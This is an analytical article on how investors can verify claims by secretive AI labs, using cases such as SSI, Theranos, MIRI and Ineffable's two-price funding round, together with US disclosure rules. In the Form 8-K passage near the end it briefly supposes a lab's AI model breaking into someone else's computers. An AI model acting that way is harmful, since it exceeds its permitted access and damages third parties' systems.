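The founders' record is the first thing to check, because most of it is public. Former co-authors can say whether a founder had the ideas or managed the people who did. A good record makes good research more likely, but it is not evidence about the lab's current method. It is also easy to inflate, since a famous paper can have dozens of authors and the lab chooses which references to suggest. Former colleagues the lab didn't suggest are more useful, especially those who left early or turned down a job. Some departures are public. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) mentions that Daniel Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025.

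The next records to check are the computing bills and training logs. A bill shows that the lab ran something large. For example, renting 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days comes to 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.44 million at $2 per chip-hour. An H100 manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so the whole run would perform about 10^24 operations. If the founder claims a run of 10^25 operations on such chips, the bill should be about ten times as large.

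The logs record how a model's error fell during training, and when runs crashed or the lab gave up on them. A lab can pick its best logs or edit them, but it can't easily edit an invoice that the investor gets directly from the cloud provider. The investor should compare the chip-hours on that invoice with the total in the logs. If the invoice covers 720,000 hours and the logs cover 200,000, the founder needs to explain the other 520,000. Even complete records can't show that the research is good, because a failed run costs as much as a successful one.

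A live demonstration rules out a lab with nothing at all, but not much else. The lab can rehearse, choose tasks it knows will work, or put someone else's model behind its own interface. The startup Nate allegedly had staff rush investors' orders through by hand. Investors can make cheating harder by bringing their own tasks, asking for the same task several times and having the machine disconnected from the internet.

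A hidden test is better. The investor writes the problems, keeps them from the lab, and runs the model on them after the lab has frozen it. The lab can still cheat if the problems resemble published ones in its training data, or if it records the problems and asks for a second attempt a week later. So the investor should write problems unlike the published ones and use them only once.

Testing a finished model isn't enough to check a claim about a training method, such as the one made by the imaginary lab with one good run in five, because a good score might come from more data or more computing power. The investor should supply fresh data and have the lab train two models on it with the same amount of computing power, one using the lab's method and the other an ordinary transformer. The investor should also pick the random starting settings and decide the number of runs in advance, so that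 the lab can't report only the good ones. Even then, a method that wins at small scale can lose its advantage at large scale, which matters a lot for AI, and nobody can rule that out without paying for the large run.

An independent expert can go further by reading the code, questioning the researchers and repeating an experiment. An investor that also backs competitors can use a "clean team", whose members may not work on competing projects and report only their conclusions. The team might report that a result held in four of five repeats, which tells the investor a lot without revealing the method. The weak point is the expert's independence. A lab can insist on a friendly reviewer, allow only two afternoons for the review, or show only the project that went well, and a reviewer who hopes to work there will be tempted to be lenient. Safety audits have similar problems.

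Stephenson and colleagues, some of whom work at an investment firm, propose replacing the human expert with software. The lab and the investor would each send an AI agent into a secure area of a computer chip that neither side can look into. The lab's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. The system releases the invention and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

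The proposal deals with Arrow's paradox if the agents can judge the invention and nobody breaks into the hardware. To make a break-in less tempting, it splits the secret among several hardware providers and gives a formula for how valuable the secret can be before they would profit by colluding to steal it. With three providers, a 50% chance of detection at each and a $100 million penalty, the limit is $2.1 billion. That might cover a single algorithm, but not everything at a lab worth $32 billion.

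Under staged access, the investor pays a little for a first look and commits more after each check the lab passes, while the lab reveals more as the investor's commitment grows. Neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. The lab can exploit this by scheduling its easiest milestones first, so the investor should ask early for the result most likely to end the deal.

### What a pass is worth

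The more often bad methods pass a check, the less a pass should change an investor's mind. Suppose an investor gives a new method a 5% chance of working, and that 90% of methods that work would pass a live demonstration, as would 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such labs, 50 have a working method, and 45 of them pass. Of the other 950, 285 also pass. That makes 330 labs that pass, of which 45 have a working method, so a pass raises the chance from 5% to about 14%.

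The investor could instead use a hidden test that passes 90% of working methods but only 5% of the others. The same 45 working methods would pass, along with 47.5 that don't work, so the chance that a passing method works would rise to about 49%. The hidden test does better because it rejects far more bad methods, while passing just as many good ones.

Investors can use these figures to calculate the payoff from success that they need to break even on average. If a failed lab returns nothing, that payoff is the amount invested divided by the chance of success. The last column applies this calculation to a lab valued at $32 billion, SSI's last reported valuation, and does not account for new shares issued in later rounds.

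| Evidence | Chance that the method works | Payoff needed to break even | Payoff needed to triple the money on average | Value a $32 billion lab must reach to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate only | 5% | 20 times | 60 times | $640 billion |
| Passed demonstration | 14% | 7.3 times | 22 times | $235 billion |
| Passed hidden test | 49% | 2.1 times | 6.2 times | $66 billion |

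An investor who would get back ten times the money from a success should refuse on the starting estimate, could just about justify investing after a passed demonstration, and should be keen to invest after a passed hidden test. By the same arithmetic, an investor with $100 million to invest and a possible $1 billion return would gain $12 million on average by investing only after a passed demonstration (0.045 × $1 billion, less 0.33 × $100 million). Investing only after a passed hidden test would gain almost $36 million on average, far more than the few hundred thousand dollars a good test costs.

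If the demonstration and the hidden test were independent, passing both would raise the chance that the method works to about 74%. They probably aren't, since a false method that fools an audience is also more likely than most to pass a hidden test. If the lab controls the demonstration so completely that 90% of false methods pass it, the investor learns nothing from a pass, and the chance stays at 5%.

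The starting estimate of 5% matters as much as the tests. An investor who thinks Sutskever's record justifies 20% would reach 82% after the hidden test, so two careful people can see the same evidence and disagree about the price. "Works" also has to mean that the method produces the payoff, because a method that beats transformers in a small experiment may never earn anybody $1 billion.

### What Nvidia saw at SSI

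Nvidia is the only outside company known to have examined SSI's research before investing in the lab. In their joint statement of July 2026, the two companies said Nvidia had entered the partnership after "rare access" to SSI's work. They did not say who had looked, for how long, or whether Nvidia's engineers had run anything themselves, so the review could have been anything from an afternoon of slides to a week of repeated experiments.

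Two people briefed on the matter told Seetharaman that the deal had come together within weeks, which is long enough to repeat small experiments but probably too short to train and test a large model from scratch. In *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, a Chinese news report, 卜 wrote that Sutskever described the research as focusing on neglected aspects of how the human brain works. According to Dina, SSI posted that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

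Press coverage made the evidence sound stronger than it was. The joint statement says that SSI has been advancing "a new research direction", and Sutskever is the only person in it who vouches for the results. It does not support SiliconANGLE's report that Nvidia had credited SSI with significant research milestones that showed real progress towards its goal.

Nvidia's investment is also weaker evidence about SSI's research than the same amount from a fund would be, because Nvidia sells the chips. Before the deal, SSI had reportedly relied mainly on Google's processors, so Nvidia won a well-known customer from a rival. SSI will also help improve Nvidia's current and future computing platforms.

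Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of the reported $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia keeps 70% of this as gross profit. Nvidia gets $2.8 billion back, which leaves $2.2 billion at risk. If the research has a 14% chance of success, a fund that invested $5 billion would need its stake to be worth about $37 billion on success to break even on average, whereas Nvidia would need about $16 billion. Nvidia's advantage shrinks if it could have sold the same chips to someone else, which is quite possible when chips are scarce.

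Nvidia has made similar arrangements elsewhere. In a letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia (2025) planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The payments were to depend on the use of that hardware, with no mention of research results.

An outsider can add Nvidia's investment in SSI to the same calculation. If Nvidia would back 90% of prominent labs whose methods work and 60% of those whose methods don't, its investment raises the estimated chance that SSI's methods work from 5% to only about 7%. The 60% is a guess, but Nvidia does own shares in nine of Etzioni's twelve labs. Its stake in SSI would be better evidence if Nvidia published what it had checked, even without the results.

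### Two pitches built on people

Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in mid-2025, a few months after Mira Murati launched it, at a valuation of about $12 billion. If the investor who complained that Murati couldn't answer questions described the pitch fairly, backers could apply little more than the first check, the team. The team was strong, with several senior researchers from OpenAI, but investors who back a team risk losing its members. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

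Later investors had more evidence to judge the lab by. From autumn 2025 Thinking Machines published some of its research and sold Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, so anyone could try its engineering. In March 2026 Nvidia made what it called a significant investment in the lab, which agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The lab released the first model of its own in July. The early backers may still do very well. They paid a lower price in return for taking a risk that someone investing a year later could largely have avoided.

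Investors can judge Ineffable Intelligence partly on public evidence. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. The lab's central idea is also public. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that AI is running short of useful human data and should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting with only the rules and improving by playing against itself.

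An investor can therefore read the argument, study the earlier results and consult experts who disagree without access to Ineffable's secrets. It is uncertain whether the success in games will carry over to other tasks. A game has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator in which a program can play millions of times, and most of the world has none of these. Investors would learn little new about Silver from another superhuman game player, and more from a hidden test on a task with no simple score, such as planning a series of experiments.

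Silver's record gives investors a better basis for investing than most founders can offer, because outsiders have confirmed so much of it. But that record is evidence only about the first half of the argument, and Ineffable's investors are funding the second half.

### Theranos and the trade-secret defence

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, was valued at $9 billion in 2014. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors that its device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In practice the device ran about a dozen. Theranos secretly did most of its tests on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified.

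Some companies did review the technology. Pfizer, the drug maker, had done so years earlier, and its scientist Shane Weber advised against working with Theranos. Holmes later sent investors a favourable report that carried Pfizer's logo. Theranos had written it, and Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logo herself. Investors who testified had taken the report for Pfizer's own opinion. A phone call to Pfizer would probably have shown them that it wasn't.

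The pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, while it was considering a deal with Theranos. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the journalist whose reporting exposed Theranos, describes how Hunter asked to see the company's lab and proposed comparing its results for 50 patients with those from Stanford's hospital. The comparison would have been an inexpensive hidden test of the right kind. Theranos refused both requests. Walgreens went ahead with the deal anyway, partly because its managers feared losing it to a competitor, CVS.

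The DeVos family office invested about $100 million in Theranos. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified that the office had not hired outside experts or visited a Theranos testing centre, and had worried that it might lose its place in the round if it asked too many questions. Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund that put in about $96 million, did more checking. Brian Grossman, who ran the investment, went to a Walgreens for a Theranos test. The staff took blood from his arm with a needle, and the fund still invested.

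Bill Maris, who then ran Google's venture fund, told Business Insider in 2015 that the fund had decided against investing in Theranos after a single visit to a pharmacy. It had sent an employee to Walgreens for a blood test, and the staff wanted more blood than a finger prick would provide.

Demonstrations at Theranos did not help visitors judge its device. Daniel Edlin, a former manager there, testified that the company had used software that could hide the device's errors from them.

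At trial, Holmes testified that Theranos had treated its changes to the commercial machines as trade secrets, on its lawyers' advice, because large competitors could have copied them. That may well be true, but a company can have a genuine secret and still lie about related facts. Theranos could have kept the modifications secret without letting investors believe that its own device ran the tests.

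In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud, over money from the DeVos family, Partner Fund Management and the lawyer Daniel Mosley. It acquitted her on four counts about patients and could not agree on three about other investors. The judge sentenced her to just over 11 years in prison. A second jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, Theranos's president, on all counts, and he got almost 13 years. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025. Holmes's secrecy defence failed on the counts where investors had lost the most, but juries don't give reasons, so the verdict is not a ruling on trade secrets.

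The SEC had already sued Holmes and Balwani in 2018. It alleged that they had told investors that Theranos would make more than $100 million in 2014, when its revenue was a little over $100,000, and had falsely claimed that the American military was using its devices in Afghanistan. Investors could have asked about both claims without knowing any chemistry. Holmes settled without admitting the allegations.

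### Donors and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

When SSI launched in 2024, Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, pointed out that it offered investors no business plan and advised them to think of their money as a philanthropic donation. Brown worried that venture capitalists might put public pension funds' savings into it. One group of donors has already spent years deciding whether to fund secret AI research.

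The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, studies how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Until 2018 it published much of its mathematical work, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, judged it on that work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked academics and its own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers, and they were not impressed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but compared its output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

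A year later the grant-maker gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had rightly changed its mind, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's published paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would withhold results unless someone made a case for releasing them, usually that publication would improve safety. Soares feared that some results might help others build dangerous systems sooner. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without first asking whether each was safe to share. MIRI continued to publish some work from its older line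 of theoretical research.

Larks, who reviews AI safety charities each year under a pseudonym, reacted within weeks. In the *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks praised MIRI's earlier work, and had donated for many years because of it, but could not "in good faith" donate that year given MIRI's "lack of disclosure". Larks also mentioned MIRI's large budget and reserves, so secrecy was not the only objection.

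Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI, giving about $2.7 million over two years in 2019 and announcing another $7.7 million over two years in April 2020, part of it from the entrepreneur Ben Delo. The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest up to then. In its note on the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee of advisers had set the amount. It did not publish a new technical review like the one from 2016. The committee may have had good private reasons, but other donors couldn't examine them, so they had to decide whether to trust the committee as well as MIRI.

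In December 2020, eight months after the record grant, MIRI's Malo Bourgon wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the secret research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. By January 2024 MIRI was prioritising policy work and public communication over research.

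The failure doesn't prove that the grants were a mistake. Most ambitious research fails, and a donor who thought MIRI had a 5% chance of a breakthrough should not have been surprised. MIRI was frank about the failure, although no outsider could have contradicted a more cheerful report. But its donors found out only when MIRI chose to tell them, and most of them still can't see what it tried or why it didn't work.

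MIRI's donors could have asked for a compromise in which a reviewer trusted by both sides read the work under a confidentiality agreement and told donors once a year whether it was making progress. MIRI might have objected that every extra reader is a risk when the information is dangerous. But the risk from one carefully chosen mathematician seems small next to a grant of $7.7 million, and a donor could have made the review a condition of the second year's payment.

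## Deal terms that stand in for disclosure

An investor who can't see a lab's research can still make the lab sign promises about it. The simplest is a warranty, a statement of fact that the seller guarantees in the share purchase agreement. For example, the investor could ask the imaginary lab whose training method won in one run out of five to warrant that an attached list contains every experiment on the method, with its result. The list need not explain the method, so the lab can keep it secret. If the lab left out thirty failures, the investor could sue for breach of contract without having to prove, as a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 would require, that anyone misled it knowingly or recklessly.

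But a warranty is worth only as much as the lab can pay, and a lab that has spent all its money on computing can't pay much. So investors also want terms that keep them informed while the lab still has money.

### Information and inspection rights

Many American start-up lawyers work from the model contracts of the NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association. The most relevant here is the *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), which reserves certain rights for a "Major Investor", one that holds at least a minimum number of shares that the parties choose. This limit means a company has to send detailed information to only a handful of shareholders, according to Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*.

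Major Investors typically get annual and quarterly accounts. According to Built In's *Founder Cheatsheet*, they may also get the budget and business plan, usually broken down by month, within the 30 days before each financial year. At a lab with no sales, the budget is probably the most useful of these documents, because investors can see how much the lab plans to spend on computing and work out when it will need more money. For example, a lab that has $2 billion and plans to spend $100 million a month will need more in 20 months.

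Inspection rights go further and let a Major Investor visit the company, examine its books and question its officers. Some investors also negotiate a right to any other information they reasonably request about the company's business or prospects. But the company can usually withhold trade secrets, which at a closed lab include most of the research that this right would otherwise seem to cover. To see that research, the investor has to negotiate an exception, usually for information it has agreed in writing to keep confidential.

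Competitors normally get none of these rights, so the definition of a competitor matters. The NVCA's model leaves a blank for the company's line of business and counts anyone in that business as a competitor. It exempts investment funds that own less than 20% of a rival and can't appoint any of the rival's directors. A fund with 19% of one AI lab and no right to a board seat could therefore receive another lab's budget, while a fund with 2% and that right could not. However, according to a footnote in the model, most large venture funds will expect an exemption by name.

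The same footnote advises caution with corporate investors that may be actual competitors. Nvidia and Alphabet both own shares in SSI and develop AI models, so a broad definition of "competitor" would deny them information. The model document also has a blank for naming an investor that will never count as a competitor. SSI's contracts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they exempt either company this way.

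Two optional definitions in the model concern investors who could create legal problems just by receiving information. One covers investors, such as state pension funds, that freedom-of-information laws might force to release what the company tells them. The other covers foreign investors. Under American law, either access to a company's "material non-public technical information" or a seat on its board can bring even a small foreign stake under national-security review. A foreign fund that insists on seeing the research may therefore face a review it could otherwise have avoided.

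Investors in a closed lab would do better to replace the standard wording with specific duties. The lab could promise to report within 30 days the result of every training run above a certain cost, or to tell investors immediately if its chief scientist leaves. The second promise matters at a lab like Thinking Machines, which raised money on the strength of its team and then lost several co-founders.

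These rights usually end when the company goes public, is sold or goes into liquidation, according to Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement*. Holders of enough shares can also amend the agreement for everyone, so a small investor can lose rights that a few large ones have agreed to give up.

### Seats on the board

A director can see more of a company's information than an ordinary shareholder can. Delaware, where most large American start-ups are incorporated, gives directors a right to examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. Directors also vote on budgets and can dismiss the chief executive. They owe duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so an investor's employee who joins the board can't use what they learn there to help a competing lab.

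An observer attends board meetings without a vote. Companies grant observer seats more readily than full board seats, but the right is weaker. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* lets the company withhold papers or send the observer out of the room to protect trade secrets or confidential legal advice, or if the observer's firm has ties to a direct competitor. A closed lab with such a clause might let an observer hear routine business but not research updates.

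Even a very large investor may have neither a board seat nor an observer's seat. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It obtained an observer's seat after Altman returned and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship.

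### Inspecting records under Delaware law

Shareholders who negotiated no disclosure terms still have one statutory right to information. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing or valuing their shares. Before 2025 the statute did not define "books and records", and some judges ordered inspections almost as broad as the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025).

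Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records on 25 March 2025. The change applies retroactively, except to demands made or lawsuits filed by 17 February (Mayer Brown, 2025). Wyrick Robbins' *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* describes a closed list of documents that includes the company's charter, board minutes, the papers directors received for their meetings and three years of annual accounts. Researchers' emails to each other and training logs are not on the list.

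A court can still order a company to produce other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need for them and strong evidence that they are essential. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raises the question of whether courts will allow this exception so often that the rule no longer limits much. For now, a shareholder who suspects that a lab's founder has exaggerated its results should ask for the slides the founder showed the board. If the slides report one success in five and the founder told investors a higher rate, the shareholder may not need the logs. But this gives a cautious lab a reason to keep research results out of its board papers, which would leave its directors less informed.

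Many shareholders have given up even this right. Start-ups often make employees waive it before they can receive shares. Juul, the e-cigarette company, relied on such a waiver when Daniel Grove, a shareholder and former employee, asked to inspect its records under California law. A Delaware judge ruled in 2020 that only Delaware's inspection law applied to the company, but did not decide whether the waiver was valid. An employee who wants to challenge a waiver would probably have to pay for the test case.

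### Paying in stages

An investor can also hold back part of the money until the lab reaches a milestone. Biotechnology investors have long done this, paying a small sum at the start and the rest if a drug passes its early trials.

Suppose an investor has agreed to put $100 million into a lab whose method has a 5% chance of working, and would get back $1 billion if it did. Paying everything at once loses $50 million on average. Now suppose the investor pays $20 million first and the other $80 million only if the method passes a test that 90% of working methods pass, but only 5% of the others. About 9% of such labs would pass, so the investor would spend $27.4 million on average and get back $45 million, a gain of $17.6 million. (This assumes that the first payment earns nothing if the lab fails the test.)

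The gain from splitting the payment depends entirely on how well the test screens out bad methods. If the lab can game the test so that 90% of bad methods also pass, the investor usually still makes the second payment and loses $47 million on average, almost as much as by paying everything at once.

Milestones based on computing are easy to check but also easy to game. If the contract releases money once the lab has trained a model with 10^26 operations, the lab can run a pointless experiment of that size and still produce genuine invoices. A benchmark score is closer to what the investor cares about, but the lab can train its model on similar questions until the score is high enough. A milestone that requires a fixed number of new researchers encourages hasty hiring. The best milestone is probably a hidden test of the kind an investor would want before investing, in a contract that specifies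 the computing budget, the number of attempts and the deadline.

Somebody also has to decide whether the lab has met the milestone. A lab that judges itself will tend to say yes. An investor with that power can withhold approval whenever it would like a lower price, and a lab with two months of cash left has no leverage to dispute it. If the board decides, the decision belongs to whoever controls the board, often the founders. An outside expert is fairer, but needs access to the research, which the lab wanted to avoid giving.

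Microsoft and OpenAI's earlier agreements limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level of AI that would match people at most valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI.

In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its corporate structure by the end of the year. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had met that milestone, without expert help, but it was unrelated to the quality of OpenAI's research. Research milestones are rarely so clear.

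Labs in demand can refuse staged payment, since another fund will often pay everything at once. Staged payment can also be a way to give a favoured investor a lower price.

### One round, two prices

When a start-up raises money, the announcement usually gives its post-money valuation, which is the company's value before the investment plus the new cash. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) put David Silver's London lab at $5.1 billion after a round led by Sequoia and Lightspeed. Forbes reported that Ineffable had sold shares at two prices. It first raised $11 million at a pre-money valuation of $55 million, then $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. Shares in the second sale cost about 61 times as much as in the first ($4 billion ÷ $66 million).

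Imagine an investor who bought all the cheap shares and also put $100 million into the larger sale.

| Valuation before the money | Investor pays | Stake when bought | Stake after both sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 million | $11 million | 11 ÷ 66 = 16.7% | 13.1% |
| $4 billion | $100 million | 100 ÷ 5,100 = 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Both | $111 million | | 15.0% |

The 16.7% stake shrinks to 13.1% because the larger sale creates new shares. In total, the investor pays $111 million for about 15% of the lab. That is an effective valuation of about $740 million, around a seventh of the announced $5.1 billion.

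The $100 million figure is invented, and the result depends on it. With $500 million in the larger sale, the effective valuation would be about $2.2 billion. The calculation also assumes that one investor bought all the cheap shares, that every share carries the same rights, and that Ineffable issued no other shares between the two sales. If the sales were several months apart, some of the increase could reflect real progress, though Ineffable was founded only in November 2025.

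British law makes the prices paid for shares easier to check than they would be in America. *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd* (CorpSignals, 2026) lists three notices of newly issued shares, dated 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026, but gives no prices. The notices themselves are on the public company register, and the standard form has a field for the price paid per share, which an American lab's Form D lacks.

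Other start-ups have done something similar. The space data-centre company Starcloud announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Benchmark had bought the first part alone at a valuation of $250 million, days before the rest, according to two people quoted in Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*. Redpoint backed Aaru, which simulates consumers for market research, at a valuation of $450 million, while the announced figure was $1 billion, according to StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Files Not So Confidentially to Go Public* (2026). Gimlet Labs announced a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous one, after a round that had three parts, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*. Weston Moyer, an investor at MVP Ventures, told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in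 recent months had two prices.

The announced figure is less misleading when more of the money came in at the higher price. In the typical case that StrictlyVC describes, the lead investor buys most of its shares at the lower price and a few at the higher one. A high price on a few shares proves very little about a company's value. Gizmodo's *Report Details the Sketchy Technique Allegedly Inflating Valuations of AI Companies* illustrates this with a lemonade stand worth a quadrillion dollars. At Ineffable, by contrast, 99% of the reported money came in at the higher price, so investors did pay $1.1 billion on those terms. The announcement misleads mainly about what the earliest buyer paid.

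### What employees and investors make of it

Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training company Mercor, started a public argument in 2026 by accusing Sequoia of investing at two prices in half a dozen recent rounds. He also accused founders of telling their staff and small investors only about the higher price.

Staff usually receive options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed exercise price. Jason Woo of the accounting firm Armanino says companies should value these options on a blended average of all the prices in the round, according to AIChief's *Mercor’s Brendan Foody Unmasks Sequoia’s Dual Pricing Valuation Tricks*. Investors reportedly paid $1.111 billion for 34.6% of Ineffable, which gives an average valuation of $3.2 billion.

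Suppose a lab with these prices offers a recruit options on "$1 million of shares". If the lab calculates the number of shares from the $5.1 billion headline valuation, the recruit gets options on 0.020% of the company, compared with 0.031% at the $3.2 billion average. The lower average should also reduce the exercise price. But if the lab later sold for $2 billion, even options priced at the average would be worthless, while the imaginary investor with 15% would have made 2.7 times their money. The recruit can't foresee this without knowing both prices, and the documents that Rule 701 requires may arrive long after the recruit has taken the job.

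Sequoia's Shaun Maguire replied that the firm had done this about five times in seven years. He said other investors are willing to pay more for a popular AI company than Sequoia is, so Sequoia buys at a lower price and the company then sells to the others at a higher one. Other defenders told Newcomer that a famous firm deserves a discount because its backing is worth more to a young company than the same money from someone else.

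That is a fair defence of charging two prices, since companies often give large customers discounts. But it doesn't address Foody's complaint about founders who mention only the higher price. A founder who does so while selling shares to a small investor may be telling a half-truth. Recruits and small investors can partly protect themselves by asking for a written answer on what the lead investor paid on average.

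### What listed shareholders' accounts reveal

A private lab can keep its accounts private, but the accounts that a publicly traded shareholder has to publish can reveal some of the lab's finances. Microsoft uses the equity method for its stake in OpenAI, so it includes a share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025.

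An outsider can use this to estimate a loss that OpenAI had not announced. The $3.1 billion is after tax, so adding back tax at the American federal rate of 21% gives about $3.9 billion (3.1 ÷ 0.79). Microsoft owned roughly 32.5% of OpenAI's business before OpenAI reorganised that October, so dividing $3.9 billion by 0.325 gives a loss of about $12 billion in three months. Using the 27% that Microsoft held afterwards would give $14.5 billion.

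Neither figure is exact. Microsoft's share of the losses depended on its contract with OpenAI and may not have matched its share of the equity. A net loss can also include large accounting charges that involve no cash, so OpenAI was not necessarily spending $4 billion more each month than it took in.

Amazon's accounts revealed less about Anthropic, in which it had invested $8 billion while the lab was still private. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic for the same quarter, after the lab had raised money at a much higher valuation. The gain reflected what investors were willing to pay for Anthropic and did not show whether the lab was making or losing money. Alphabet reported an $8 billion gain on a single private company in early 2025 without naming it, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

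Two-price rounds can produce gains of this kind within weeks. The imaginary investor in Ineffable paid $111 million for a stake worth $767 million at the announced valuation. If that investor were a listed company, it could report a gain of about $656 million, even if the lab had learned nothing in the meantime.

Nvidia and Alphabet, both listed companies, own shares in SSI, but their accounts are unlikely to show its losses. Companies normally use the equity method, under which they report their share of a business's profits or losses, only if they own at least about 20% of the business or have significant influence over it. At SSI's last reported valuation, even $5 billion would buy less than 16%. If SSI raises money at a new price, the change may show up in both companies' results, combined with gains and losses on their other private investments.

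## What a lab must disclose when it sells shares to the public

A lab that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, whereas outsiders had to estimate OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's results. The lab registers the sale with the SEC, normally on Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus. Anthropic, which keeps its training methods secret, published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. By 19 November it had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

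### From confidential draft to first trade

A company can begin by sending the SEC a confidential draft. The agency's staff send back questions, and the company answers them and revises the draft, sometimes over several rounds. If the company drops the sale at this stage, the public never sees the draft. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced in a few sentences that it had submitted a draft. It published the notice under Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned sale but add very little about it.

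AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives and bankers pitch the shares to large investors. Readers can then compare the drafts to see which warnings the lab added or softened. The public had 24 days between Anthropic's filing and the first trade, while the SEC's staff had the drafts for almost five months. The SEC later publishes its comments and the company's replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so Anthropic's will not appear before mid-December 2026.

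SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require. They don't test its models or judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The staff also pay attention to what executives say outside the prospectus. In 2004 Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it shortly before the sale.

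Once listed, the lab files the same reports as a private company that has reached 2,000 holders of record. It announces major events on Form 8-K, which has a heading for serious cyberattacks on the company but none for AI incidents. If a lab's model broke into someone else's computers, the lab might therefore have no specific duty to report the break-in on the form, though it could choose to.

### What the rules ask about technology

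The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what goes into a prospectus, and three of its items matter most to a lab.

Item 101 requires a lab to describe its products, how it earns money and, where they are material, the new products it is developing and the patents or licences it relies on. Item 105 requires it to disclose risk factors, the things that make an investment speculative or risky, with generic risks at the end. If this section runs past 15 pages, the lab must add a summary of no more than two pages. Item 303, known as management's discussion and analysis, requires managers to explain the company's results and cash needs, along with any known trend or uncertainty that is reasonably likely to affect them materially. Macquarie's investors accused the company of breaking this rule. If a lab's managers know that the next generation of models will cost $20 billion more than the lab has, they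 must tell investors.

None of these items mentions AI. The SEC has declined to write AI-specific rules and relies on materiality, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. In 2025 the agency's own Investor Advisory Committee called companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*

A lab therefore does not have to publish its code, its training data or a list of its experiments. It can tell investors that the business depends on a secret training method without describing the method. It also does not have to reveal what it spends on safety. Accounting rules require a total for research and development spending, and a lab can include both safety work and work on making models more capable in that total.

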